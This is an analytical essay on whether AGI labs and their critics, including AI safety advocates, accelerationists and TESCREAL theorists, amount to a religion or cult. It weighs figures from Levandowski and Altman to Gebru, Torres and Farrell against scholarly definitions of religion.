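Way of the Future had a doctrine, a legal form and a tax status, so the word "religion" clearly applies to it. But it is weak evidence about the labs, because Levandowski never led one and there is no sign that their leaders joined his church. He was best known at the time for a lawsuit in which Google's self-driving company accused Uber of using trade secrets he had taken. He later pleaded guilty to stealing one, and Donald Trump pardoned him. He closed the church around the end of 2020 and gave its money, about $175,000, to a civil-rights organisation, then announced in 2023 that he was reviving it.

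AGI House, a San Francisco "hacker house" where researchers live and meet, is closer to the labs. Cade Metz of the New York Times visited it in May 2026, on the day Pope Leo XIV presented an encyclical about AI, and the Spokesman-Review reprinted his report as *At the epicenter of AI, Pope Leo's warnings are dismissed*. Jeremy Nixon, a former Google researcher, founded the house with Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI employee who had recently joined Anthropic. Many founders and important researchers from both companies came to its first gatherings.

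Nixon told Metz that his generation of scientists had grown up on books like Richard Dawkins's *The God Delusion*, had rejected traditional religion, and saw AI as a more real and more powerful alternative. He expects AI to cure diseases and do other things that religions say their gods can do. One evening, he and his friends discussed the encyclical and wondered whether the Vatican might use AI to "create a New Jerusalem". Afterward, he said that AI "represent[s] something analogous to the Second Coming".

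Some of this sounds playful, and "analogous to" makes it a comparison. Rayan Krishnan, whose company tests AI models, gave Metz better evidence. He said people were "matter-of-factly saying that they are looking to build a machine God", and that they weren't being ironic. But Krishnan doesn't name any of these people or say how many he has met. Metz describes the belief as increasingly common among researchers but quotes only Nixon and Krishnan in support, and neither runs an AGI lab.

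Nixon also told Metz that the people in control of AI are still just trying to get rich or solve some problem in mathematics. Critics quote this much less often than his comparison of AI to the Second Coming, his case for which rests entirely on what AI will be able to do. A reader of *Building a machine God* (2026), a post on the blog New Savanna that reproduces part of the article, objected that equating God only with power is nihilistic. A believer might also reasonably object that Nixon has described very good medical care, which falls short of a Second Coming.

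### The machine god and the machine demon

An argument that Hao describes probably matters more to how the labs behave than any chant. People in the industry, as she tells it, imagine two possible outcomes, a machine god and a machine demon, and believe that they have to build the god before somebody else builds the demon. Spelled out, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. Someone will build AGI, and nobody can prevent it.
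2. Whoever builds it first will largely determine what it is like.
3. Built well, it could solve most human problems. Built badly, it could enslave or destroy us.
4. Other builders are less careful or less well-meaning than we are.
5. We should therefore build it first.

Sigal Samuel found a similar pattern in a 2023 Vox article, which Christianity Today excerpts as a sermon illustration. She summarized it as the argument that life as we know it may soon end, so we have to bet on something that can save us, and because so much is at stake, we should bet everything. The physicist Max Tegmark has mocked the heads of the four big American labs for each saying that the technology is too dangerous for anyone else to build.

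The argument doesn't depend on the god or the demon. In a May 2015 email that later came out in litigation, Altman told Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. If one company doesn't build powerful AI, he writes, others will do so nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He wants to deny those countries chips so that the democracies can be more careful and still stay ahead.

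So the argument isn't religious, although it can still be wrong. The first premise is a claim about politics, and safety advocates who want an international ban dispute it. The second assumes that the builder stays in control, which Yudkowsky thinks won't happen. The fourth looks most like faith, since every lab claims to be more trustworthy than its competitors and they can't all be right, but people hardly need a religion to believe that about themselves. Each new lab founded to make the race safer also added a competitor to it. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, and Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI. Sutskever objected to giving Musk majority control of OpenAI because it risked an "AGI dictatorship", according to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of an investigation by The New Yorker. Musk later started his own lab.

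### Leaders who object to the religious talk

Some of the people critics have in mind have made the same criticism. In March 2023 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on Twitter that he sometimes thought much of the enthusiasm for AGI was "misplaced religious impulses from people brought up in a secular culture". The labs' defenders can cite this as evidence that at least one lab founder saw the resemblance and disliked it, while critics can cite it as an insider's report that he saw it around him.

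Amodei objects at greater length in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay about what AI might achieve if everything goes well. He says he is often put off when AI company leaders and other public figures talk about the world after AGI as if it were their mission to bring it about single-handedly, "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He thinks it is dangerous to see practical technological goals "in essentially religious terms". In the 2026 essay he also warns against thinking about AI risks in a "quasi-religious way", and says prophecies of doom and of salvation are unhelpful for basically the same reasons. Amodei is making a mild form of the cult charge, though he heads a lab that Sankar would include in the cult.

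Anyone can write a disclaimer, so it's fair to compare his with the rest of what he writes. He expresses some very large hopes in the 2024 essay. Palladium's *The Rival Theologies of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) picks out the largest, that medicine might improve fast enough for most people now alive to live as long as they want. *Machina deus*, a post on the blog Continuations, finds a "deep longing" beneath what it calls a veneer of rational argument.

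I don't think "veneer" is fair. Amodei rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days, because experiments on cells and animals take time, data may be missing, some systems are chaotic, and laws restrict what people can do. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as gene editing, drives more than half of the progress in biology. Small numbers of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and often years later than they could have. For example, scientists had known about the bacterial mechanism behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. He concludes that many more talented researchers, human or artificial, could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. Unlike a prophecy, this is an argument a biologist could dispute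 at every step. He also says there is no guarantee that the longer lifespans he discusses are biologically possible.

A critic could reasonably say that Amodei still writes in a prophetic tone, even though he rejects the vocabulary of prophecy. In the 2026 essay, humanity faces a "rite of passage" and a final test, which he imagines playing out on thousands of worlds, and whether we survive depends on "our spirit and our soul". He says that writing the earlier essay felt like giving form to beautiful music that had been echoing in his head for years.

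Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made fun of his rivals in a June 2024 interview. He said it was a "pretty big turnoff" when people in the industry talked about building one true AI, adding, "It's almost as if they think they're creating God or something". According to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Sounds Off on Developing AI*, he also said that nobody should hoard the technology. He had a commercial interest in this position, since Meta was giving away its Llama models and testing a tool that let online creators make AI versions of themselves. Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg doesn't want to hear your talk about an AI 'God'* (2024) describes the interview as a discussion of that strategy, in which the future would not consist of a single AI. His mockery is good evidence that the talk existed and that a competitor found it ridiculous, but not of how many people meant it.

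### Money, recruits and morale

The obvious alternative explanation is that the talk is useful, because a company that promises to transform the world can ask investors for more money than one that promises better software. In *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI*, an interview about her book, Hao connects vague promises about AGI with the industry's rapid growth and its demand for data and electricity. When Amy Goodman interviewed Hao for Democracy Now!, she said that people had seen Altman as a prophet and, making a pun, that it was time to discuss profit. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that governments benefit too, because the idea of an unstoppable race gives them an excuse not to regulate the AI that already exists.

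The evidence is best on recruitment. OpenAI began as a non-profit that couldn't match Google's resources, and Hao says Altman deliberately used his idea about companies and religions to compensate. According to the summary of the New Yorker investigation, the pitch to employees was "You're going to save the world", and programmers took significant pay cuts to join. Sutskever told the New York Times in 2018 that he had turned down offers worth several times what OpenAI paid him, though OpenAI still paid him more than $1.9 million in 2016.

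Recruitment also shows the limits of the explanation. A mission persuades people to work for less pay only if they believe in it, so at least some of the recruits were sincere. And someone who invents religious talk to raise money ought to use it mostly in front of people with money, but the oddest incidents here happened in private. Sutskever burned the effigy in front of OpenAI's own leaders and talked about the bunker to people who already worked there. In public, as Samuel observed, most of the industry's leaders put their ideas in secular language. A wish to raise morale could explain the chant and perhaps the effigy, but it doesn't explain the bunker talk well, since that can't have reassured employees.

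I suspect the belief is mostly sincere and that the companies have sustained it because it is profitable. Both can be true, and a founder who believes his own pitch is likely to make it more convincing.

### How much the belief explains

Belief explains the labs' beginnings fairly well. When DeepMind started in 2010, and OpenAI in 2015, AGI was an unfashionable goal that brought in no revenue, and people interested only in money had safer ways to make it. Belief also helps to explain why the heads of these companies signed a statement that their product might cause human extinction. That is an unusual thing to tell customers and regulators, though some critics consider it a disguised boast.

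Altman's dismissal in November 2023 is the closest thing to a test of whether belief outweighs money. The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith* treats it as a quarrel among believers. Big Think, summarising Hao, describes a rift between those who thought only a for-profit company could raise enough capital to build AGI and those who thought private capital would corrupt the purpose. Nobody on either side disputed the purpose. But the board also had ordinary complaints. It said Altman had not been consistently candid, and the adaptation of Hao's book mentions a breach of the company's safety procedures. Sutskever told fellow board members that Altman shouldn't have his "finger on the button for AGI", which combines a belief about AGI with a common worry about a boss.

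Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever himself, had signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned. Employees were soon to be able to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Money wasn't their only reason, since many were loyal to Altman and many presumably thought the mission would fail without him. Still, those willing to risk the company for the mission lost in less than a week.

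Meta is a rougher comparison. In June 2024 Zuckerberg mocked people who thought they were creating God. By July 2025 he was presenting his own vision of superintelligence as a tool for "personal empowerment" (Fortune, 2025). Fortune's main complaint was that Meta had the resources to build it but no meaningful reason to. Zuckerberg may have come to share the belief he had mocked, but more likely he saw what his competitors were doing and didn't want to be left behind. If a company whose leader mocked the belief ends up in the same race as the companies that supposedly hold it, the belief can't be a major reason the race continues.

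Amodei comes close to giving an economic explanation when he writes in the 2026 essay that AI could be worth trillions of dollars a year, and is "such a glittering prize" that civilisation finds it very hard to impose any restraint on it. I think money and competition explain most of what the labs now do. The main things they don't explain are who started the labs, why they did it so early, and why some of them keep warning the public about their own work. The belief that AGI is possible, fairly near and extremely important explains these, and people can hold that belief without expecting a rapture.

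## Who has made the counter-charge, and whom does each version cover?

Several AI safety advocates have described the beliefs of the AGI labs or the accelerationists as a religion. This is awkward, because most safety advocates share the belief that AGI is possible, fairly near and extremely important. Other critics call both sides religious. They think the people who fear superintelligence belong to the same faith as the people building it, so their version of the counter-charge also covers any safety advocate who uses it.

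### Safety advocates against the builders

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, helped lead the 2023 campaign for a pause as president of the Future of Life Institute. More than 33,000 people signed its open letter. In an AP news report (2025) on the technology industry's religious language, he called the heads of the four big American labs "modern-day prophets" with four versions of the Gospel, and accused some companies of a "pseudoreligious pursuit to try to build an alternative God".

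Tegmark's charge doesn't cover everyone who works on AI. He thinks that, with regulation, AI could help cure diseases and make people more productive, and he calls the race to build a God "quite fringe". Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, has predicted since the 1990s that people will merge with machines, and expects us to have multiplied our intelligence a millionfold by 2045. Tegmark's most serious claim is that the scientific case for such ideas is no stronger than the case for a religious afterlife. A scientist could test that claim without deciding whether Kurzweil is religious, though Kurzweil eventually concedes in the same report that AI is his religion.

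Tegmark is inconsistent about the value of religion. He uses "pseudoreligious" as an insult, but he also treats religious texts and Greek myths as wisdom when he warns that humans who play gods in them come to a bad end. The religious metaphor fits his allies too. AP begins its report by comparing Geoffrey Hinton to a prophet because he goes around warning people, and Hinton says of AI, "It really is godlike."

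Leahy, Alfour and colleagues made a more careful version of the charge in *The Compendium*, a long case against the race to AGI published online in 2024. They blame the race on "ideologically motivated individuals", whom the big technology companies now support. They describe the ideology as the belief that AI will bring extreme power to whoever builds it first, and that building it is the main quest of our era. Humanity, they write, must oppose this ideology to survive.

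The summary by Leahy and colleagues doesn't mention a religion or a cult. That makes the argument better, because a lab executive can accept or reject each half of the description, and a reader can compare it with what executives have said. But Leahy and colleagues share more of the labs' belief than they might like. They expect AI to become so powerful that it "is best described as a god compared to humans". They differ from the labs mainly in thinking that nobody will be able to control it, so whoever builds it first gains nothing.

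Geoffrey Miller has made the accusation at least twice, against different people. In 2023 his target was e/acc, a small movement. He asked members of a forum for effective altruists to recommend serious critiques of it, and when one of them accused e/acc of worshipping entropy, Miller called the charge accurate.

By September 2025 the group he accused was much larger. In his speech to the National Conservatism conference, the "trendy millenarian cult" included "tech bros", AI developers, venture capitalists, rationalists and effective accelerationists. For all of them, he said, superintelligence will be the new prophet, saviour and god. As evidence, he cited their talk of summoning the "sand-god", a joke about silicon chips, which are made from sand.

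The rationalists are an odd group to include on this list, since many of the most alarming warnings about AI began with them and Miller had opened the same speech with the risk of human extinction. He could reasonably say that plenty of rationalists still hope for a good superintelligence one day. But listeners new to the subject would have heard that some of the main people behind the warnings belonged to the cult, which is close to what Sankar said on Fox News a year later.

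In the part of his exchange with Sankar that the Institute for Family Studies reprinted, Miller talked about ideology and did not mention a cult. Sankar had just given a speech comparing technology founders with America's Founding Fathers. Miller said that the AI industry had almost no beliefs in common with national conservatives, and described its people as secular, liberal "transhumanists" who view the human species as a "bootloader" for superintelligence. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.)

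Miller was open about his political purpose. After someone posted excerpts from The Verge's report on LessWrong, under the title *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI*, he told sceptical readers that accelerationists had a big influence on Donald Trump and that conservative influencers were an effective way to fight them. He said he had tried to reach his audience through beliefs they already held. Their religious faith explains why he chose to warn them about a false god, but it gives nobody else a reason to think the warning is true.

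Balwit (2026), chief of staff to Dario Amodei at Anthropic, replies in *Searching for God in Silicon Valley* to the claim about a God-shaped hole, which Miller and Sankar both made. She says that "building God" is a running joke at Bay Area parties, and that nobody she has met thinks they are making anything supernatural. Krishnan had the opposite impression of the people he heard talking about a machine God, but both may be right, because someone can seriously expect to build a machine with godlike abilities and still think of it as a machine. Balwit does accept some of the resemblance to religion, writing that a community of materialists has ended up, without meaning to, inside something with "many of the working parts of a faith".

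### Who was answering a cult charge?

None of these speakers seems to have been answering a cult charge, so none was making a *tu quoque*. Tegmark was talking to a reporter about religious language. Leahy and colleagues were arguing for global rules on AI. Miller challenged Sankar a year before Sankar called effective altruism a doomsday cult.

Published examples of a safety advocate responding to the cult charge by calling the accuser's side a cult are hard to find. The obvious occasion for one came in April 2026, when Andreessen blamed an "apocalypse cult" for the attack on Altman's home. The suspect had cited Yudkowsky's influence in a podcast interview. According to Religion News Service, Yudkowsky insisted that "only law can prevent extinction" and put some of the blame for the violence on the accelerationists, but in that account he doesn't call them a cult.

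In 2023, Miller complained that e/acc's supporters portray people who worry about AI as weak, effeminate and neurotic, and replied that their own "fetishistic submission to AI" wasn't very macho. His reply has the same form as the counter-charge, but it concerns manliness rather than religion.

A clearer case comes from a defence of effective altruism against Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, the critics who coined "TESCREAL". *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the movement's own forum, turns their complaint about millenarianism back on them. It traces almost everything they say on the subject to early and mid-twentieth-century theological and ideological arguments, and calls their perspective specifically religious and philosophical. This is a real *tu quoque*, but Gebru and Torres criticise both camps and are not accelerationists. It also has the usual weakness, since Torres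 could have borrowed every term from a theologian and still have described effective altruists correctly.

### Gebru and Torres on one movement

Gebru and Torres have made the most detailed case that doomers and accelerationists belong together. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harm AI does. They wrote their paper, published in the journal First Monday in 2024, to explain how AGI became a dominant goal in AI, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's web page about the paper.

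TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to escape the limits of the human body, mind and lifespan. The extropians of the 1990s were transhumanists with libertarian politics. Singularitarians think the Singularity will be good and want to help bring it about. Cosmists look forward to people merging with machines and spreading through the universe. Longtermism, which grew out of effective altruism, is the view that improving the distant future is one of our most important moral priorities.

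The argument, as Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises it, runs roughly as follows:

1. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism. The early eugenicists tried to improve the population by controlling who had children. A second wave, from the 1990s, hoped that genetic engineering could do it within a single generation.
2. The other six ideologies have close historical ties to transhumanism, and many of the same people belong to several of them.
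3. All seven share an eschatology, in which AGI brings utopia if its values are the right ones and doom if they aren't.
4. Their communities have kept some of the eugenicists' prejudices, including a preoccupation with IQ.
5. Billionaires who hold these views, or at least share the vision of the future, have put tens of billions of dollars behind them. In this way the ideologies drive the race to AGI, even though many people who work on it don't hold them.
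6. A machine that can supposedly do anything has no defined use, so nobody can design proper tests of what it should and shouldn't do. Such a machine can't be made safe.
7. Talk of existential risk makes this worse, because it lets companies present themselves as guardians of humanity while avoiding responsibility for the harm they do now.

Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build systems with well-defined purposes instead.

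Only step 3 has much to do with religion. Most of the history concerns eugenics, and it can't prove much about people alive today, since we can't infer what an effective altruist in Berkeley thinks from a biologist's opinions in 1957. Gebru and Torres know this, so in step 4 they quote leading figures in the movement. Step 6 is a separate argument about engineering, and it doesn't depend on knowing about transhumanism or disapproving of it.

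Step 5 contains the claim about causes. In the encyclopedia entry *TESCREAL*, Torres describes AGI as integral to a "grand eschatological vision" in which people give a superintelligence the task of "paradise-engineering", a phrase from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Like belief in general, this vision explains how the labs began better than what they do now.

### An inch apart

The paper puts the two camps in one movement, even though they fight. Torres addressed why they do in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, written soon after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Altman. On a map of ideologies five feet across, Torres writes, accelerationism and effective altruism would be about an inch apart. AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as bias and the exploitation of workers, would be three feet away.

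Torres admits some large differences between accelerationists and longtermists. Verdon puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AGI at "zero or near zero", whereas many longtermists think AGI will kill everyone unless somebody works out how to control it. Longtermists want governments to intervene, which accelerationists mostly oppose. Torres also says that e/acc wants to maximise energy consumption, while longtermists want to maximise moral value. But Torres finds that both camps want an enormous civilisation spread across the galaxies, that neither insists its members should be biological, and that both think the loss of all consciousness would be a catastrophe.

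The best evidence that doomers and accelerationists share some views is what they have said themselves. When someone on Twitter asked for a kind of e/acc that made exceptions for nuclear weapons, bioweapons and a few other things, Rob Bensinger of Yudkowsky's institute replied that the term for that was "doomer". Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI during Altman's absence, described himself as a doomer who was "basically e/acc on literally everything" except the attempt to build human-level AI. Verdon has said that EA and e/acc "align on quite a few things".

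So doomers and accelerationists do resemble each other. Their hopes for the next million years seem very close, but their views on what a government should do next year are nearly opposite. Many doomers want it to stop the most advanced AI research, while accelerationists want it to do nothing.

Torres told Religion News Service that any attempt to bring about the TESCREAL utopia would end in human extinction, and that even the best outcome of the AGI race would eliminate our species. In the loose sense of the word, this is an eschatology too. According to Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. On policy, Torres therefore has a surprising amount in common with Yudkowsky, who also expects AGI to end humanity and wants the research stopped.

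### Brennan and Lazar's objections

The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan concedes to Torres that Yudkowsky and Andreessen argue from shared premises. Both think that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI is one of the technologies that matter most, and that our descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would notice that both parties believe in voting and in the right to criticise the people in charge, a common background we call liberal democracy. Outsiders need a similar name for the shared background of Silicon Valley's arguments, and "TESCREAL" can be that name.

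Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. Plenty of effective altruists worry about advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle other galaxies. The objection seems right, and it matters most for recent recruits to AI safety such as Hinton and Bengio, whose alarm didn't depend on an interest in immortality.

Brennan is less convincing on Andreessen. Brennan told Religion News Service that it felt dishonest to lump Andreessen in with the rationalists, because he expects AI to be transformative only in the way the internet was. Many safety advocates think it could kill everyone or give us immortal lives in a vast structure around the sun. But Brennan's own essay counts Andreessen among those who expect a very strange future, and Andreessen seems to agree. *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres's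 article in Truthdig, quotes him hoping that AI will help with everything "from curing all diseases to achieving interstellar travel", which is far more than people expect of the internet. Andreessen also put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile, perhaps as a joke at Torres's expense.

Brennan also answers the claim that TESCREALism is a secular religion that atheists invented because their lives lacked meaning and hope. Atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, Brennan writes, and if working together for a better world makes a religion, "I'm all for religion." This answer covers the search for meaning but not the more exotic items on Torres's list, such as immortality or the resurrection of people whose bodies were frozen, which are hardly standard among people who want a better world.

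Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University who works on AI, told Religion News Service that TESCREAL is "highly polemical" and ignores strands in the history of AI that don't fit the story. If few scholars have engaged with it seriously, he said, it is because Gebru and Torres use social media to attack anyone who disagrees with them. Torres replied that the idea is relatively new and increasingly used. Torres also said that whether it is polemical is a matter of opinion, and that people have good reason to be upset about a movement so dangerous and so often racist.

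Torres's reply addresses tone and popularity but not Lazar's point about history. Researchers were hoping for machines with human-level intelligence in the 1950s, decades before the extropians. Anyone writing a fair history of AGI would have to weigh how much of today's ambition comes from those researchers and how much from the transhumanists. Torres can still argue that the transhumanists mattered most in founding DeepMind and OpenAI, but that claim is narrower than the one about the ideologies driving the whole race to build AGI.

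### Rival sects

Henry Farrell draws a similar picture, starting from science fiction. In *What OpenAI shares with Scientology* (Farrell, 2023), written during the struggle over Altman's job, he traces the beliefs of both camps to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who gave "singularity" its present meaning and predicted in 1993 that we would create superhuman intelligence within about thirty years. Kurzweil mostly welcomed the prospect, while Yudkowsky saw a danger, and Yudkowsky's followers mixed Vinge's idea with Bayesian probability (a method for updating beliefs as evidence comes in) and some fan fiction. Farrell calls the result a syncretic religion, meaning one put together from parts of other things, and says that the founders of the labs borrowed its terms wholesale.

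Farrell makes two qualifications that people who quote the Scientology joke tend to leave out. The first is that most people working on existential risk are very probably not true believers. He thinks a few are enough, because most of the field's money and jobs point in one direction and others adapt to them. The second is that the comparison fails in two ways. Machine learning works, whereas Scientologists' gadgets are good only for fleecing customers. And a Scientologist's beliefs make money for the organisation, whereas someone who is deeply worried about AI has a reason not to sell it. Farrell thought this tension between God and money explained the fight at OpenAI, and he advised readers to bet on money winning.

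In a column for The Economist a month later, Farrell added the accelerationists as the other sect in a "religious schism". He begins with Henri de Saint-Simon, a French utopian who proposed a religion of progress two centuries ago, with Isaac Newton as its chief saint and a council of 21 people to direct the sciences. The religion broke up into feuding sects, and Friedrich Hayek later wrote about the collapse with relish. Farrell is amused that Andreessen's sect now treats Hayek himself as a saint. The parallel is neat, though it works mostly as ridicule. He mainly wants people to stop listening to either sect and attend to practical questions about AI.

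By August 2026 this way of talking had reached the Washington Post's opinion pages. In *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith*, Shullenberger (2026) compares the industry to the "burned-over district", the part of New York State that had repeated religious revivals in the nineteenth century. He thinks the rivalry between Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI resembles a feud between "splinter sects" as much as a commercial contest, because their founders all want a nearly divine superintelligence.

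Shullenberger also argues that this happened because AI turned the technology industry's attention from means to ultimate ends. His example is Yudkowsky, whom he calls a prophet and who as a teenager called the pursuit of superintelligence a "temporary definition of Good". A teenager's manifesto from the 1990s is weak evidence for what three large companies want in 2026, especially since Yudkowsky went on to campaign against them. Shullenberger also objects that Yudkowsky never went to college and has no technical training. That might be a reason for journalists not to call him an expert, but it can't be a reason to dismiss the warnings in general, since Hinton and Bengio have the training and give similar ones.

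Several other critics also group the camps together. Greg Epstein calls them "sects or denominations" whose members "really want to convert us all", and Opinio Juris' *Conjuring the End* (2025) treats e/acc and effective altruism as two sides of one "quasi-spiritual coin". Another Religion News Service article quotes the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna's slogan, "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster". But their complaint there is about interests. They think warnings about AI's power advertise it and attract funding, which could be true even if nobody involved believed in anything.

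### What the camps have in common

These critics' historical evidence is stronger than their metaphors. Several future rivals met like-minded people on the Extropians' mailing list, including Yudkowsky, Legg, Nick Bostrom, whose work helped make AI risk respectable in universities, and Ben Goertzel, who went on to found modern cosmism. Torres told this history in *How Effective Accelerationism Divides Silicon Valley*, an interview on the podcast Tech Won't Save Us.

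In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, whose stated mission, as quoted in Truthdig, was "to accelerate toward artificial intelligence". The same year he wrote that the Singularity was a good thing and that people should help to make it happen. Verdon could have made either statement. Yudkowsky has since changed his mind about the danger of AI, and the institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues for stopping AI development.

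Yudkowsky continued to influence the labs after he had begun to worry, for example by introducing DeepMind's founders to Thiel. In 2023 Altman credited him with getting "many of us interested in AGI" and said he had been "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Altman also thinks Yudkowsky deserves a Nobel Prize, according to Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*. Yudkowsky probably didn't welcome the praise, and Altman had something to gain by naming his harshest critic as an inspiration. Still, Altman's claim about Yudkowsky's influence is plausible, because people who spent the 2000s reading that superintelligence would decide humanity's future might well conclude that they should build it themselves.

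Anthropic's links are more recent. Many of its founders had ties to effective altruism, and they raised early money from backers connected with the movement. One of these backers, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded the movement's largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. Torres calls Anthropic "essentially an EA company". That overstates the connection, because the firm has so much outside capital and so many paying customers, but any account of its founding has to include effective altruism.

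This history rules out a simple story in which one group of believers set out to build a god and another group, with no part in it, raised the alarm. It doesn't show that the camps believe the same things today, since people often leave a movement because they have come to disagree with it, as Torres did.

### The damage to the safety advocates' version

Critics of both the labs and the safety advocates mostly call someone religious for believing that a superhuman intelligence is coming soon and will either save the world or end it. That test covers Hinton and Leahy as well as Altman, and it covers Yudkowsky most clearly. A safety advocate who calls the labs religious therefore needs a different test, one that covers the labs but not the advocate.

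The advocate could propose devotion as a better test. Someone who warns the neighbours not to build an idol isn't worshipping it, even if they all think it will have real powers. This is a good answer to the phrase "machine god", and Tegmark's accusation survives if he means that the labs revere what they are building and he doesn't. It doesn't answer Torres, whose charge of eschatology doesn't depend on worship. It doesn't work well for Yudkowsky either. He has hoped for a future of perfect health and immortality, as Farrell notes, and objects to superintelligence mainly because nobody yet knows how to build one that would bring about that future.

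Setting aside everything they share, the camps still disagree over how likely AI is to escape control and whether governments should prevent people from building it. The advocate would have had to argue about these engineering and political questions anyway. A legislator persuaded by Gebru and Torres will discount both Yudkowsky's warnings and Altman's promises. Andreessen gains nothing from this, since Gebru and Torres put him in the movement too, but he was only asking the legislator to leave AI alone.

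The table sorts the main versions by whom they accuse.

| Speaker | Target | Does it include AI safety advocates? | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark, 2025 | Heads of the big American labs and the race to superintelligence | No | To win support for regulation |
| Leahy and colleagues, 2024 | People who think building AGI first is the quest of our era | No, though they say the labs have co-opted many safety efforts | To stop the race |
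| Miller, 2023 | E/acc | No | To find good arguments against e/acc |
| Miller, 2025 | AI developers, investors, accelerationists and rationalists | Yes, the rationalists | To recruit conservatives for a ban |
| Gebru and Torres, 2024 | Seven ideologies behind the pursuit of AGI | Yes | To replace AGI with systems that have defined uses |
| Farrell, 2023 | Rationalists and accelerationists | Yes, though he thinks most are not true believers | To turn attention to practical questions |
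| Shullenberger, 2026 | The founders of the leading labs, with Yudkowsky as their prophet | Yes, through Yudkowsky | To explain why the industry talks about ultimate ends |

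## Is the comparison with religion accurate?

The answer depends partly on what counts as a religion, which scholars of religion disagree about. Their definitions range from ones that exclude almost everyone in the AI debate to ones that include almost everyone in it, as well as trade unionists and devoted music fans.

### Gods or functions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Religion* describes two main approaches to defining religion. Substantive definitions identify a religion by what its followers believe in. In 1871 the anthropologist Edward Tylor proposed "belief in spiritual beings" as the minimum, which covers Hindus, ancient Athenians and the Navajo as well as Christians. It leaves out forms of Buddhism without gods, so later scholars added impersonal powers such as karma or the Dao. In 1902 William James described religion as the belief that there is an "unseen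 order" and that our highest good lies in adjusting ourselves to it.

Functional definitions classify a belief by what it does for the people who hold it. The sociologist Émile Durkheim defined a religion as any system of practices that unites people in a single moral community. The theologian Paul Tillich defined it as whatever concern organises a person's values. Neither definition requires a god, so Marxism and nationalism can qualify. Transhumanism can too, at least for Torres, who has acknowledged that it filled "a religion-shaped hole" after a loss of evangelical faith, according to Religion News Service.

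James's definition fits e/acc well, since Verdon and Bayeslord describe a hidden tendency in the universe and tell people to act in line with it. But James did not make clear whether an unseen order could be an ordinary part of nature or society. The philosopher Kevin Schilbrack requires a religion to involve something "superempirical", meaning something that cannot be observed and that nothing observable produced. Thermodynamics fails this test because physicists can measure heat, though a universe that literally had a will might pass. A superintelligence would also fail, however powerful, because engineers would have built it.

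Other scholars count features. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a list of five: belief in superempirical beings or powers, ethical norms, worship, benefits for participants, and a sense of being a distinct community. A group with three of them is a borderline religion. A trade union would qualify because it has ethical norms, a sense of being a distinct community, and benefits for its members, whose pay it negotiates. Scholars can avoid this result by requiring belief in superempirical beings or powers, but that also excludes most effective altruists.

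### Why scholars avoid "cult"

"Cult" used to mean worship, and Christian catechisms once divided religious life into creed, cult and code. In everyday English it now suggests a manipulative leader and followers who have stopped thinking for themselves. Many scholars therefore say "new religious movement", which leaves open how a group treats its members.

The LessWrong post *Is rationalism a religion* argues more bluntly that calling a movement a religion is a way to imply, without saying so, that its followers are dogmatic, and that "cult" is a stronger version of the same charge. The post defends its writer's own community, but its account fits Sankar's move from "religion" to "doomsday cult" rather well.

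Even the neutral term "new religious movement" implies that a group is religious, so anyone who applies it to an AI lab needs a definition of religion that the lab meets.

### What scholars of religion find in AI

In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) compared popular science books about robotics and AI with early Jewish and Christian apocalypses. Believers in those apocalypses felt alienated from the world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected to live there in purified bodies. The science writers resented the limits of the body and looked forward to a virtual world, which they would enter by copying their minds into machines. They expected to be immortal there because a copy can always be copied again. Geraci later told AP that these writers replace God with cosmic laws of science.

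In *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement*, an excerpt from a later book, Geraci calls Apocalyptic AI a new religious movement. He also distinguishes apocalyptic beliefs from merely eschatological ones, a distinction the cult dispute usually misses. In the ancient apocalyptic texts, evil seems to be winning, but God ends the old world and replaces it with a better one, so believers are "fundamentally optimistic". Hollywood disaster films are only eschatological because they show the end without the new beginning.

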